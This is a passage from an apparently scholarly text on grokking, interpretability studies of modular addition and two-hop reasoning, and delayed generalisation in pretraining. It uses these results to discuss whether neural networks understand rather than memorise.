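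| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 29, which is 2.41 points behind 13. Multiplying the scores by about 2 is enough to make 13 a hundred times as probable as 29. The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, but the principle is the same. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from other random starting points, they found the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run.

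### Checking the algorithm by removing parts of it

The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. A good fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove part of a network's activity. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

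Nanda and colleagues also looked at the final stage, where the network turns its internal activity into scores. The algorithm needs only ten directions in that activity, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. When the researchers kept only these ten, the loss fell by half. When they removed only these ten, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. The researchers could follow the calculation from the two inputs to the answer, whereas many studies of larger networks show only that some feature affects the output.

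### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

In this run, accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. To find out what happened before the rise, Nanda and colleagues measured two kinds of loss at different stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the five frequencies are removed. Removing them should affect memorised answers fairly little, because those are spread thinly over all the frequencies, but it should do much more damage to answers that come from the algorithm.

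Memorisation took the first 1,400 epochs. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was getting the training sums right without the five frequencies. During circuit formation, from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training loss stayed low and held-out loss stayed high. But excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to depend on the algorithm even for sums it had already memorised. Restricted loss and the total size of the weights began to fall. During cleanup, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers, the weights shrank sharply and the held-out loss suddenly dropped.

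Accuracy on new sums did not visibly improve until after the algorithm was largely in place, because remnants of the memorised answers interfered with it. Suppose that 55 + 71 is a held-out sum, and that remnants from memorising other sums add 3 points to the wrong answer, 40. The algorithm favours the right answer, 13, over 40 by a margin that grows slowly from 0 to 4 points. When the margin is 2.9, the network answers 40, and when it is 3.1, it answers 13. The answer has gone from wrong to right, although the algorithm has barely improved. If the remnants shrink at the same time for thousands of sums, the network will start answering many of them correctly within a short period.

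The jump in accuracy therefore doesn't mark a moment of insight. But Nanda and colleagues could measure the gradual change only because they already knew which five frequencies the finished network would use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues also concede that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Their method could not be used to tell whether a network learning an unfamiliar task was going to reach a general solution.

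### Why a general method replaces a memorised one

By the end of memorisation the network already fits its training data almost perfectly, so it is puzzling that training should change it any further. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often add to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

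The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can lower the prediction loss further by becoming more confident, but this normally takes larger weights, which increase the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it can produce a given level of confidence with small weights. When a network contains both a memorising circuit and a general one, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

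Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new sum, just as LOOK-UP needs a new entry for every time of fall. The general circuit, like EQUATION, handles new sums without storing anything more. It therefore becomes the more efficient circuit once the number of sums passes a critical size, which Varma and colleagues put at somewhat under 1,500 for addition modulo 113.

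Efficiency alone would not produce a delay, so the general circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simple simulation with one memorising circuit and one general circuit. When they made the general circuit the less efficient one, held-out loss never fell. When they let the two circuits develop equally fast, held-out loss fell straight away, with no grokking.

They also tested the theory on real networks. To study memorisation alone, they trained networks on sums with random answers, which follow no rule. Networks trained on more of these sums needed larger weights to reach the same confidence. Networks that used the general method did not need larger weights as the number of sums grew.

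Varma and colleagues also tested a new prediction, which they called ungrokking. They trained a network on the complete table until it made no mistakes, then continued training it on only a small part of the table. The network already had every sum in that part right, but when the part was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero. This happened at almost the same size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts, because a stronger penalty falls on both circuits. A person who had worked out how to add on a clock face would not forget the method by practising a few sums, but the network kept its general method only while that method could fit the training data with a smaller weight-decay penalty than memorising could.

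They also looked for networks in which the two circuits end up evenly matched. Of 200 runs near the critical size, at least six ended with middling accuracy, including one at 83 per cent. The theory allows for this result but does not require it.

Varma and colleagues admit that their explanation is incomplete. The network in Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition networks, however, grokked only with weight decay or a substitute, such as randomly switching off units during training. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary weight updates slightly favour efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow. They also do not explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn.

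### When grokking happens

If this account is roughly right, grokking should occur only when there is enough data to favour the general method but not enough for the network to learn it straight away. Nanda and colleagues found roughly this pattern for addition modulo 113. Networks grokked when they trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the table. With 60 per cent or more they generalised without a delay, and with 10 or 20 per cent they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Table size also matters. For addition modulo 401, which has a much larger table, a network trained on 20 per cent generalised at once, while networks trained on 5 or 10 per cent only memorised. The same group found that a network trained to add five-digit numbers grokked when it had only 700 examples, but not when it continually received new ones.

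Whether a network groks also depends on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes, mainly on division modulo various primes, using half of each table for training. The smallest networks could not even learn the training equations. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, although many had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Only networks larger than these memorised first and generalised later.

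Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorisation and generalisation. They measured how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers and to generalise on real division. Both times fall as networks grow, but memorisation speeds up more. Grokking should begin at about the size where memorisation becomes faster than generalisation. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, this predicted size was almost perfectly correlated with the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

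Song and Ye extended the trend to larger primes, which have larger tables. It implied that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, where "consistently" means that all ten runs at a given size showed some delay, even of a single epoch. This was only approximately right. A few sizes still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes they tried did at 193, 197 or 199. At 197, one size showed a delay in eight of ten runs, but it lasted only one or two epochs. Their formulas also imply that very large networks should stop grokking, but their measurements do not establish where that limit lies, or whether it exists.

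Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) describes it in networks trained on images, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker and the training set-up somewhat unusual. The delay is not a sign of deeper learning, since a network that generalises at once may have learned an equally general method. Grokking is useful mainly because it separates memorisation from generalisation in time, so researchers can study each in turn.

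### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found the rotation algorithm, or some variation of it, in every network they trained with weight decay that generalised correctly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that not all networks learn this algorithm. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied how much the networks could use attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each input contributes to the result. Ordinary transformers tended to learn the rotation method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. With attention switched off, a network also reached perfect accuracy but had learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

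The Pizza also begins with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 8 and 10 all add to 6 modulo 12, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 3 and 9. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

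The method has a weakness that the Clock does not share. The numbers 12 and 6 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock face, which lies on every line at once. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is there too, although the two pairs have different sums. The scores reflect this:

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91 per cent, and with all six it made no mistakes.

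Networks also use methods other than these two. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer networks with many different settings, and among those that reached perfect held-out accuracy, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in circles. Among deeper networks, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these networks' methods for later. A perfect score on held-out sums is strong evidence that a network has some general method, but very weak evidence about which one. Even when all its answers are right, a network may not solve a problem the way a human or a textbook would.

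### Why networks do not only memorise

Neural networks can do more than memorise. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on about 3,800 sums, and it went on to answer nearly all of the other 8,900 correctly. A memorised table of the training sums would not have supplied those answers, and guessing would have been right less than 1 per cent of the time. Recombining familiar pieces would not have helped either, since each problem consists of only two numbers and an equals sign.

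Shallow cues are no better as an explanation. In the full table of addition modulo 113, every answer from 0 to 112 occurs equally often, and this is still true if we look only at sums whose first number is 55. Neither number gives any information about the answer without the other, so a network has to combine the two in the right way. In this case, researchers know how the network combines them and have checked their account by removing parts of the calculation.

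The result also bears on the octopus argument. The network learned the circular order of the numbers solely from patterns among arbitrary symbols. Bender and Koller can accept this as one more relation among forms, since the network cannot learn from those symbols that people use 55 to count sheep or coconuts. But the result counts against their assumption that the octopus, without meaning, could only memorise replies, because training on a limited set of pairs produced a method that works for the rest.

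The refutation is narrow, however. The held-out sums came from the same table as the training sums and used the same 113 symbols, so they were unseen but not out-of-distribution. The number 113 is built into the angles that the addition network's weights produce, so the network has no setting like EQUATION's g to change, and researchers would have to retrain it to add modulo 127. Even within a single table, success depends on the operation. The networks that learned to divide modulo 97 found no rule for x³ + xy² + y.

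It is risky to generalise from modular addition to philosophical arguments. Modular addition has an exact rule that fits into a very small network, and researchers trained that network on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, which is not how developers train large language models. Nanda and colleagues could also recognise the algorithm because the trigonometry was already familiar. No one has a comparable formula for deciding whether the repeatability objection defeats Singer's third premise or his fourth, so researchers who searched a language model's weights for a general method of judging objections would not know in advance what it should look like.

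## Grokking and chained reasoning: networks that join two facts

A network doesn't have to draw an intermediate conclusion to add two numbers modulo 113, but most arguments require at least one. Singer's first three premises imply that a gift would prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, and that result, together with premise 4, implies a duty to give. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied one of the simplest cases, in which a network has to join two facts it learned separately. The network had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought in which to write down the intermediate result.

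### Composition and comparison

Wang and colleagues generated an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations to other entities chosen at random, which makes 40,000 basic facts. The data consist of arbitrary symbols, but a basic fact has the form "Barack's wife is Michelle". In the composition task, the network combines this with a second basic fact, such as "Michelle was born in 1964", to reach the inferred fact that Barack's wife was born in 1964. In the comparison task, the network compares two entities on an attribute such as age, so "Anna is 30" and "Ben is 40" imply that Anna is younger. That task used 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each.

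The network trained on every basic fact. The researchers isolated a small share of these facts, 5 per cent for composition and 10 per cent for comparison, by leaving every inferred fact that used them out of the training data. For composition, the training data contained 7.2 inferred facts for each of the other basic facts, or about 274,000 in total. This was a little over a third of all the inferred facts that follow from those other facts.

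A held-out question joins two facts that have each appeared in other inferred facts, but never together. An out-of-distribution question joins two facts that the network saw in training, but never as part of an inferred fact. Because the network has trained on both facts, ignorance of them cannot explain a failure.

On the composition task, the network got more than 99 per cent of its training data right after about 14,000 steps, but until then had scored no higher than 9.2 per cent on held-out questions. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it was nearly perfect on those too. It scored zero on out-of-distribution questions, even after 2 million steps. Larger networks learned composition in fewer steps but also failed on out-of-distribution questions. The network also grokked the comparison task, where it did learn to answer out-of-distribution questions.

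The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of inferred to basic facts. At 18 to 1, the network answered 96.7 per cent of held-out questions correctly before it had finished fitting its training data, although that data already contained about 95 per cent of the possible inferred facts. When Wang and colleagues added more entities but kept the ratio fixed, the speed hardly changed. They say this corrects the idea, which Varma and colleagues share, that grokking depends on a critical amount of data.

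The two findings are compatible because both follow from the efficiency of the competing circuits. In modular addition, extra sums make only the memorising circuit less efficient. In the artificial world, extra entities bring extra basic facts, which the network has to store whatever method it uses. At a ratio of 7.2, a network that memorises everything stores about 314,000 facts, while one that composes stores at most two copies of the 40,000 basic facts. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so neither method gains an advantage, but raising the ratio adds far more to the memorising network's total.

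### The spouse of the author of *Frankenstein*

The second copy is the key to the failure on isolated facts. Suppose the question is who was the spouse of the author of *Frankenstein*. The network receives three tokens, "Frankenstein", "author" and "spouse", and processes them in eight layers, one after another. After grokking, it works as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 5, it looks up the author of *Frankenstein*. By layer 5, the activity at the token "author" represents Mary Shelley.
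2. Over the same layers, the activity at the token "spouse" goes on representing the relation of being someone's spouse.
3. In layers 6 to 8, the network combines the two, looks up Mary Shelley's spouse and answers "Percy Shelley".

Wang and colleagues traced this route by reading off which entity each layer's activity would predict if that layer were the last. They also replaced activity at one point with activity from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. The intermediate entity could already be read at layer 5 when grokking began, but replacing it had little effect on the answer. At that stage the network was probably going straight from three memorised tokens to a memorised answer. As grokking went on, the same replacement changed the answer much more often. The first method alone would have found "Mary Shelley" in the network's activity long before the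 answer depended on it.

Now suppose that "Mary Shelley's spouse was Percy Shelley" is an isolated fact. If the question is just who Mary Shelley's spouse was, the network answers correctly because it can look the fact up in its lower layers. In the longer question, it doesn't arrive at Mary Shelley until layer 5 and can't go back to the earlier layers, so it needs a copy of the fact in the upper layers. During training, the network builds such copies only for facts that serve as the second step of some inferred fact, because a copy of an isolated fact wouldn't help it predict the training answers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that on out-of-distribution questions layer 5 still represented the right intermediate entity and the right relation, so the failure occurs in the second look-up.

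Comparison avoids this problem because neither look-up depends on the other. To judge whether Mary Shelley was born before Jane Austen, a network can look up both birth years at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers. It stores isolated birth years in the same place as the others, so it can compare them just as well.

In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues left some entities' attribute values out of the training data and included only some of their comparisons with other entities. To compare two such entities, a network had to find two suitable intermediaries among hundreds of facts. The grokked network answered 99.3 per cent of these questions correctly and had inferred most of the missing values. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, received the facts in their prompts and scored 37.3 per cent at best, where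 guessing would give 33.3. The test favoured the small network, which alone had trained at length on those facts. But most of the large models' chains of thought that ended in the right answer contained invented facts or errors of logic, so their correct answers were poor evidence of correct reasoning.

### Letting layers share what they store

If the network fails because its upper layers lack facts that the lower layers have, sharing weights between the two halves should help. Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four. The network then learned to answer out-of-distribution composition questions, though much more slowly than held-out ones.

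Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the composition experiment and varied the two steps separately. An ordinary network eventually succeeded when only the first fact was isolated, but stayed near chance whenever the second was, as the layer-based explanation predicts. They also tested whether a network represents an entity in the same way when different facts lead to it. A question could, for instance, identify Mary Shelley as the writer of *Frankenstein* or as William Godwin's daughter. They took the layer-5 activity for an entity reached by one route and inserted it into a question that used another. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later the answer stayed correct, indicating that the network had come to represent the entity independently of the route. Accuracy on held-out questions rose over the same period.

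Their explanation of the second step adds something to the earlier one. When a question concerns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output. Training on isolated facts therefore gives the upper layers no practice in working something out from an intermediate result. Zhang and colleagues also built a looped network, in which activity passes through the same layers twice, and tested it both on artificial facts and on sentences drawn from Wikidata, an open database of general knowledge:

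| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network | Looped network, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in inferred facts | Used in inferred facts | Perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Used in inferred facts | Improves late | 97% | 98% |
| Used in inferred facts | Isolated | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

A looped network with a more modern design did less well, scoring 54 per cent when joining two isolated artificial facts. Looping reduces the problem without removing it, but the size of the improvement is strong evidence that the failure comes from how an ordinary transformer stores facts and not from a general inability of neural networks to chain them.

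### Grokking with real-world facts

Real text seldom spells out enough consequences of each fact to produce grokking. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used a set of Wikipedia-based questions with only about one inferred fact for every two basic ones. They raised the ratio of inferred to basic facts by having a language model generate more of both. For the comparison questions, 120 basic and 60 inferred facts became 1,000 and 8,000, and for the composition questions, 200 and 100 became 800 and 5,000. They then trained a small transformer from scratch on the enlarged data.

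The network repeated the pattern from the artificial world. On out-of-distribution comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, it scored 96 per cent, against 59 per cent for a network without the extra data. On composition it scored 93 per cent when the facts had appeared in other inferred facts and 7 per cent when they had not. The "95-100%" in Abramov and colleagues' summary is true only of comparison. Gains were also modest when the network had to extract the facts from full Wikipedia paragraphs.

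Some of the generated facts were false. Abramov and colleagues report that this could help, because it made the network rely on how relations fit together, but they acknowledge that a network trained on false facts may also repeat them.

### Reasoning without written steps in current models

A chatbot can usually get around the problem by writing out the intermediate fact. Once it has written that the author of *Frankenstein* was Mary Shelley, the lower layers can look up her spouse as they would for a direct question. Reasoning without written steps is still useful. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that can take two steps for each one it writes could in principle reason twice as deeply in a chain of thought of the same length.

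Joining two facts is surprisingly hard for models of moderate size. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) concludes that they can learn it only from a great deal of training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, the largest models had 8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers gave the models three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question that required joining two of these facts. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The largest ordinary transformers reached about 50 per cent when the prompt contained nothing else, but they lost most of this advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

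In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task closer to philosophy, using arguments like "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, so Socrates is mortal". The models could draw such conclusions, but here too irrelevant material caused trouble, and they tended to guess at random when the prompt contained distracting premises. A three-layer network that the researchers trained on similar problems also guessed for a long time, then abruptly reached 100 per cent accuracy. Since the premises were in the prompt, the difficulty was in picking out the relevant ones, not in retrieving them from the weights.

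The best current models can do much more without written steps. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites two findings about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released around the start of September 2026. Subramani found that it performs strongly on questions that require several steps, and Nanda showed that it can solve complex reasoning tasks with no chain of thought. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of this link. So as models get better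 at predicting the next token, they also get better at unwritten reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a system trained to predict text cannot reason.

Jeffrey Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes help, and many people suspect that looping is one of them. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer. Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese translation of that article with an introduction, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra writes shorter chains of thought because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. So even if the rumours are true, looping may explain only a small part of what Astra can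 do.

### Known premises and missed conclusions

Composition is closer to following an argument than modular addition is, and a model could fail at philosophy in a similar way. For example, a little-known ethicist might hold that a promise binds only if the person who receives it relies on it. Elsewhere in the model's training text, someone might remark that nobody can rely on a promise they have never heard. Together these claims imply that, on the ethicist's view, a promise whispered to a sleeping man does not bind. A model might state each claim correctly but miss the conclusion when it has to answer at once, because the second claim was never a step in any reasoning it trained on. Asking the model only to restate the premises would not reveal this failure.

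The same model could do very well on Singer. Philosophers have often combined his premises with one another and with rival principles, so the premises resemble facts that the composing network had already seen used in many inferences. The network answered nearly every new question about facts of that kind. It had learned a rule, which a stochastic parrot in the crude sense would not have done, but the rule worked only on facts the network had met in the right role. Similarly, a model that succeeds with new combinations of familiar premises could still fail when one of the premises is unfamiliar in that role.

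The comparison with philosophy is loose in some respects. A step in an argument is seldom a simple look-up, and these experiments do not test whether a network can judge how plausible a premise is. A frontier model has also trained on far more varied text than the small networks, and that text may present most philosophical ideas in many roles. In ordinary use the model can write out its reasoning, which may or may not improve its judgement of objections.

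A researcher could use the example of the sleeping man to test for this weakness. They could first prompt the model for each claim separately, then ask whether the promise binds, once with written steps and once without. If the model produces both claims but reaches the conclusion only with written steps, it has probably stored the claims in a form that it cannot use in the middle of a chain of reasoning. If it fails even after writing both claims down, the problem is that it cannot infer the conclusion from them.

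## Grokking in language-model pretraining and the inference to understanding

The small networks in the grokking experiments went over the same examples thousands of times. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, the model usually goes through its text about once, and that text mixes recipes, court judgments, computer code and philosophy. Nanda and colleagues also tested their addition network on the task it was trained to do, using new sums, while developers train a language model on web pages and test it on a different task, such as answering exam questions.

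These differences make grokking hard even to define. When nearly every passage is new to the model, a low training loss already reflects some ability to predict unseen text, so there is no clear stage at which the model has only memorised. Grokking may also be rarer, because a steady supply of new examples can prevent it, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' experiment with five-digit sums. Pretraining constantly supplies new examples of a common skill such as spelling, but it may supply only a few hundred of a rare skill, which makes a delay between memorising and generalising more likely. Such a delay would barely show in the average loss over all the text.

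### Delayed gains by subject

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They compared ten versions of the model, saved at equal intervals during pretraining. In each of four areas (maths, code, common sense and chemistry), they tracked 10,000 passages from the training text and 10,000 test questions. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed close to its final value. Before testing each version, they briefly trained it to follow instructions, and they left out test questions that had probably leaked into the training text.

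Li and colleagues found no point at which the whole model moved from memorised answers to general ones. Different passages reached a low loss at different times, and test scores in each area began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal. This took many more memorised passages for maths and code than for common sense and chemistry. They then grouped the maths passages by when the model had memorised them and the maths questions by when it began to answer them consistently, and matched groups with similar content. In the four matched pairs they present, the loss on the passages levelled off before accuracy on the questions jumped, and the delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later. They call this "local" grokking.

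Some of this pattern comes from the method. If researchers group together the questions that a model starts answering correctly at a certain step, accuracy on that group will jump at that step, whatever caused the improvement. The delay also has an ordinary explanation, because the model kept reading new maths after it had memorised the old. The addition network, by contrast, never received a new sum, so its improvement had to come from a change in how it handled the sums it already had. "Memorised" is also an odd label, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can settle before the model has reached some of the passages.

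The evidence from inside the model is more informative. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. A passage's pathway is the list of experts that process it, layer by layer. Early in training, most passages followed nearly identical pathways. The pathways diverged as the model memorised the passages, and after the loss had levelled off, related passages shared more of their pathways again. We would expect this if the model was replacing separate ways of processing similar passages with a common one.

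The similarity of the pathways also correlated with test accuracy, at between 0.93 and 0.98 in the four areas, while training loss predicted accuracy poorly. But these correlations come from at most ten saved versions, and two quantities that both drift steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Only intervening on the pathways would establish that the answers depend on them.

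### Delayed gains in grammar

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, came closer to the original experiments by constructing something like held-out data. They trained small models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on ordinary web text and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. From each sentence the researchers extracted a short phrase, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", containing the word that differs and the context needed to judge it. They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and used the unexposed pairs as held-out data.

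Training lasted 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, with a test every 100 steps. The lag is the number of steps between reaching 80 per cent accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching it on the unexposed ones. In three runs of the 60-million-parameter model, the lags were as follows:

| Grammatical pattern | Ungrammatical example | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | Raymond is selling this sketches. | 100–500 |
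| Subject and verb (verb changed) | Paula reference Robert. | 300–500 |
| Subject and verb (subject changed) | The student perform. | 300–900 |
| Irregular past forms | The mushroom gone bad. | 500–600 |
| "There is" constructions | There is willing to be a cat existing. | 400–500 |

To test whether such lags could arise by chance, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the same pairs into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. For each pattern, in at least two of the runs, random groups seldom produced a lag as long as the real one. The number of bits needed to encode the grammatical phrases, which is higher when the model gives them a lower probability, also fell mostly during the lag. Over the same period, a few of the model's attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another, formed a stronger link between the word that differs within a pair and the word that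 determines its form.

These five patterns come from a collection of 67. The models learned 19 of the others too quickly to show a lag and never mastered another 27, and a sixth pattern that passed all the filters showed no lag. Phrases that appear word for word on the web also tend to consist of common words, so the models may have done better on exposed pairs because the words were familiar. Comparison with random groups of equal size cannot rule this out. Muckatira and colleagues also stress that a model may have seen a rule applied in other phrases even if it has not seen a particular phrase. For example, a model that had never read "this sketch" had certainly read "this house".

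### Delay as evidence of a rule

"Grokking" is a misleading word for what Li and colleagues found, because there was no fixed training set and the test was a different task. Muckatira and colleagues add that the extra training in following instructions makes it unclear whether the gains came from pretraining alone. They call their own result an "analogue" of grokking, which is fair. Their models improved first on phrases from the training text and then on other phrases, but the two improvements were only a few hundred steps apart, compared with more than 100,000 in Power and colleagues' division example. "Delayed generalisation" would describe both pretraining studies without suggesting a sudden change of method.

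Delayed generalization is weak evidence that a network has found a rule. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses grokking in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which one useful feature competes with irrelevant ones. The model can give the useful feature nearly the right weight and still do badly on new cases, because leftovers from fitting the irrelevant features interfere. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) studies even simpler models, which only add up weighted inputs. It cites an earlier paper about a linear model that, according to its title, "groks without understanding". The evidence that a network learned a rule for modular addition is strong because researchers worked out the algorithm and removed parts of it, and it would be just as strong if the network had learned the algorithm without delay.

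### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz include grokking in a wider theory of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. A model has it when it forms a feature, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet also has a feature for transport infrastructure, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. In another study, researchers found a feature for eyes that responds to the colon in a typed smiley.

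State-of-the-world understanding links features to represent facts. In a simplified picture, a large weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature, so activating the first activates the second. In a real model both features are spread over many units, but the principle is the same.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that yields them all. Beckmann and Queloz say that a circuit called an induction head falls short of this because it does not embody a principle that connects facts, even though it is general enough to work on random tokens. If a text mentions Michael Jordan and later contains "Michael", the circuit finds the earlier "Michael", identifies the token that followed it and makes "Jordan" more probable. The modular-addition circuit qualifies because one procedure replaces thousands of separate sums and also produces those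 missing from the training data. Grokking is evidence for principled understanding because researchers can observe this replacement as it happens. Beckmann and Queloz note that the network typically becomes less complex in the process, as one would expect if a short rule is replacing a long list.

They conclude that the addition circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers place on explanatory understanding, at least functionally. That is generous, because the network has at most one of the six abilities on Hills's list, drawing the right conclusion in a new case. It cannot follow or give an explanation of why 55 + 71 is 13. "Principled" describes its method well, but in philosophy, much of what a reader wants to know is whether a model can give reasons.

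Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system that only stores its training data has none. A system understands more if it predicts well across a wider range of conditions and its internal model captures more compactly how things depend on one another. Freeborn thinks that neural networks often have a real but "fractured" understanding, made up of fragments that are each reliable in one region but not united by a small set of principles. He leaves language models for separate treatment because they raise two questions that people often confuse: whether a model understands language, and whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world.

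### Rules beside memorised answers and shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz reach a similar view of language models from evidence about their internal workings. A large model has room for many mechanisms and little pressure to use only a few, so it usually runs several in parallel for the same task. They call the result a "motley mix".

When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates that the sum is about 92, another indicates that it ends in 95, and a third that it ends in 5. None of them does the whole addition as a schoolchild would, but together they make 95 the most probable answer. Recalling a fact can work similarly. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make both basketball and football more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives.

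Some of the mechanisms are general procedures, others are crude cues, and others reproduce memorised text. In modular addition, weight decay eventually removed the memorised answers because a rule could replace them, but much of what a language model has to predict follows no rule. Nobody can derive the date of Singer's essay or the exact wording of its opening, so a model has to memorise them, and it keeps them alongside whatever general methods it has found.

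In a 2025 study that Beckmann and Queloz summarise, Merullo and colleagues partly separated memorisation from the mechanisms a model uses more generally. They relied on curvature, which reflects how steeply the model's loss, averaged over many different texts, rises when some of its weights are changed slightly. Weights that belong to a mechanism the model uses all the time have high curvature. If weights serve only to reproduce one memorised passage, changing them raises the loss on that passage but hardly moves the average, so their curvature is low. When Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature components, the model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

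This gives some reason to think that a model might be able to reason about an argument without reciting what others have written about it. Researchers could repeat the removal and test the model on Singer's essay, with the premises in the prompt. If the model could no longer recite the standard replies but could still identify which premise an objection attacks, it would not be relying on recitation. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the removal also damages factual memory, and judging an objection about foreign aid takes some knowledge of foreign aid.

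### Rules fixed in training and rules found on the spot

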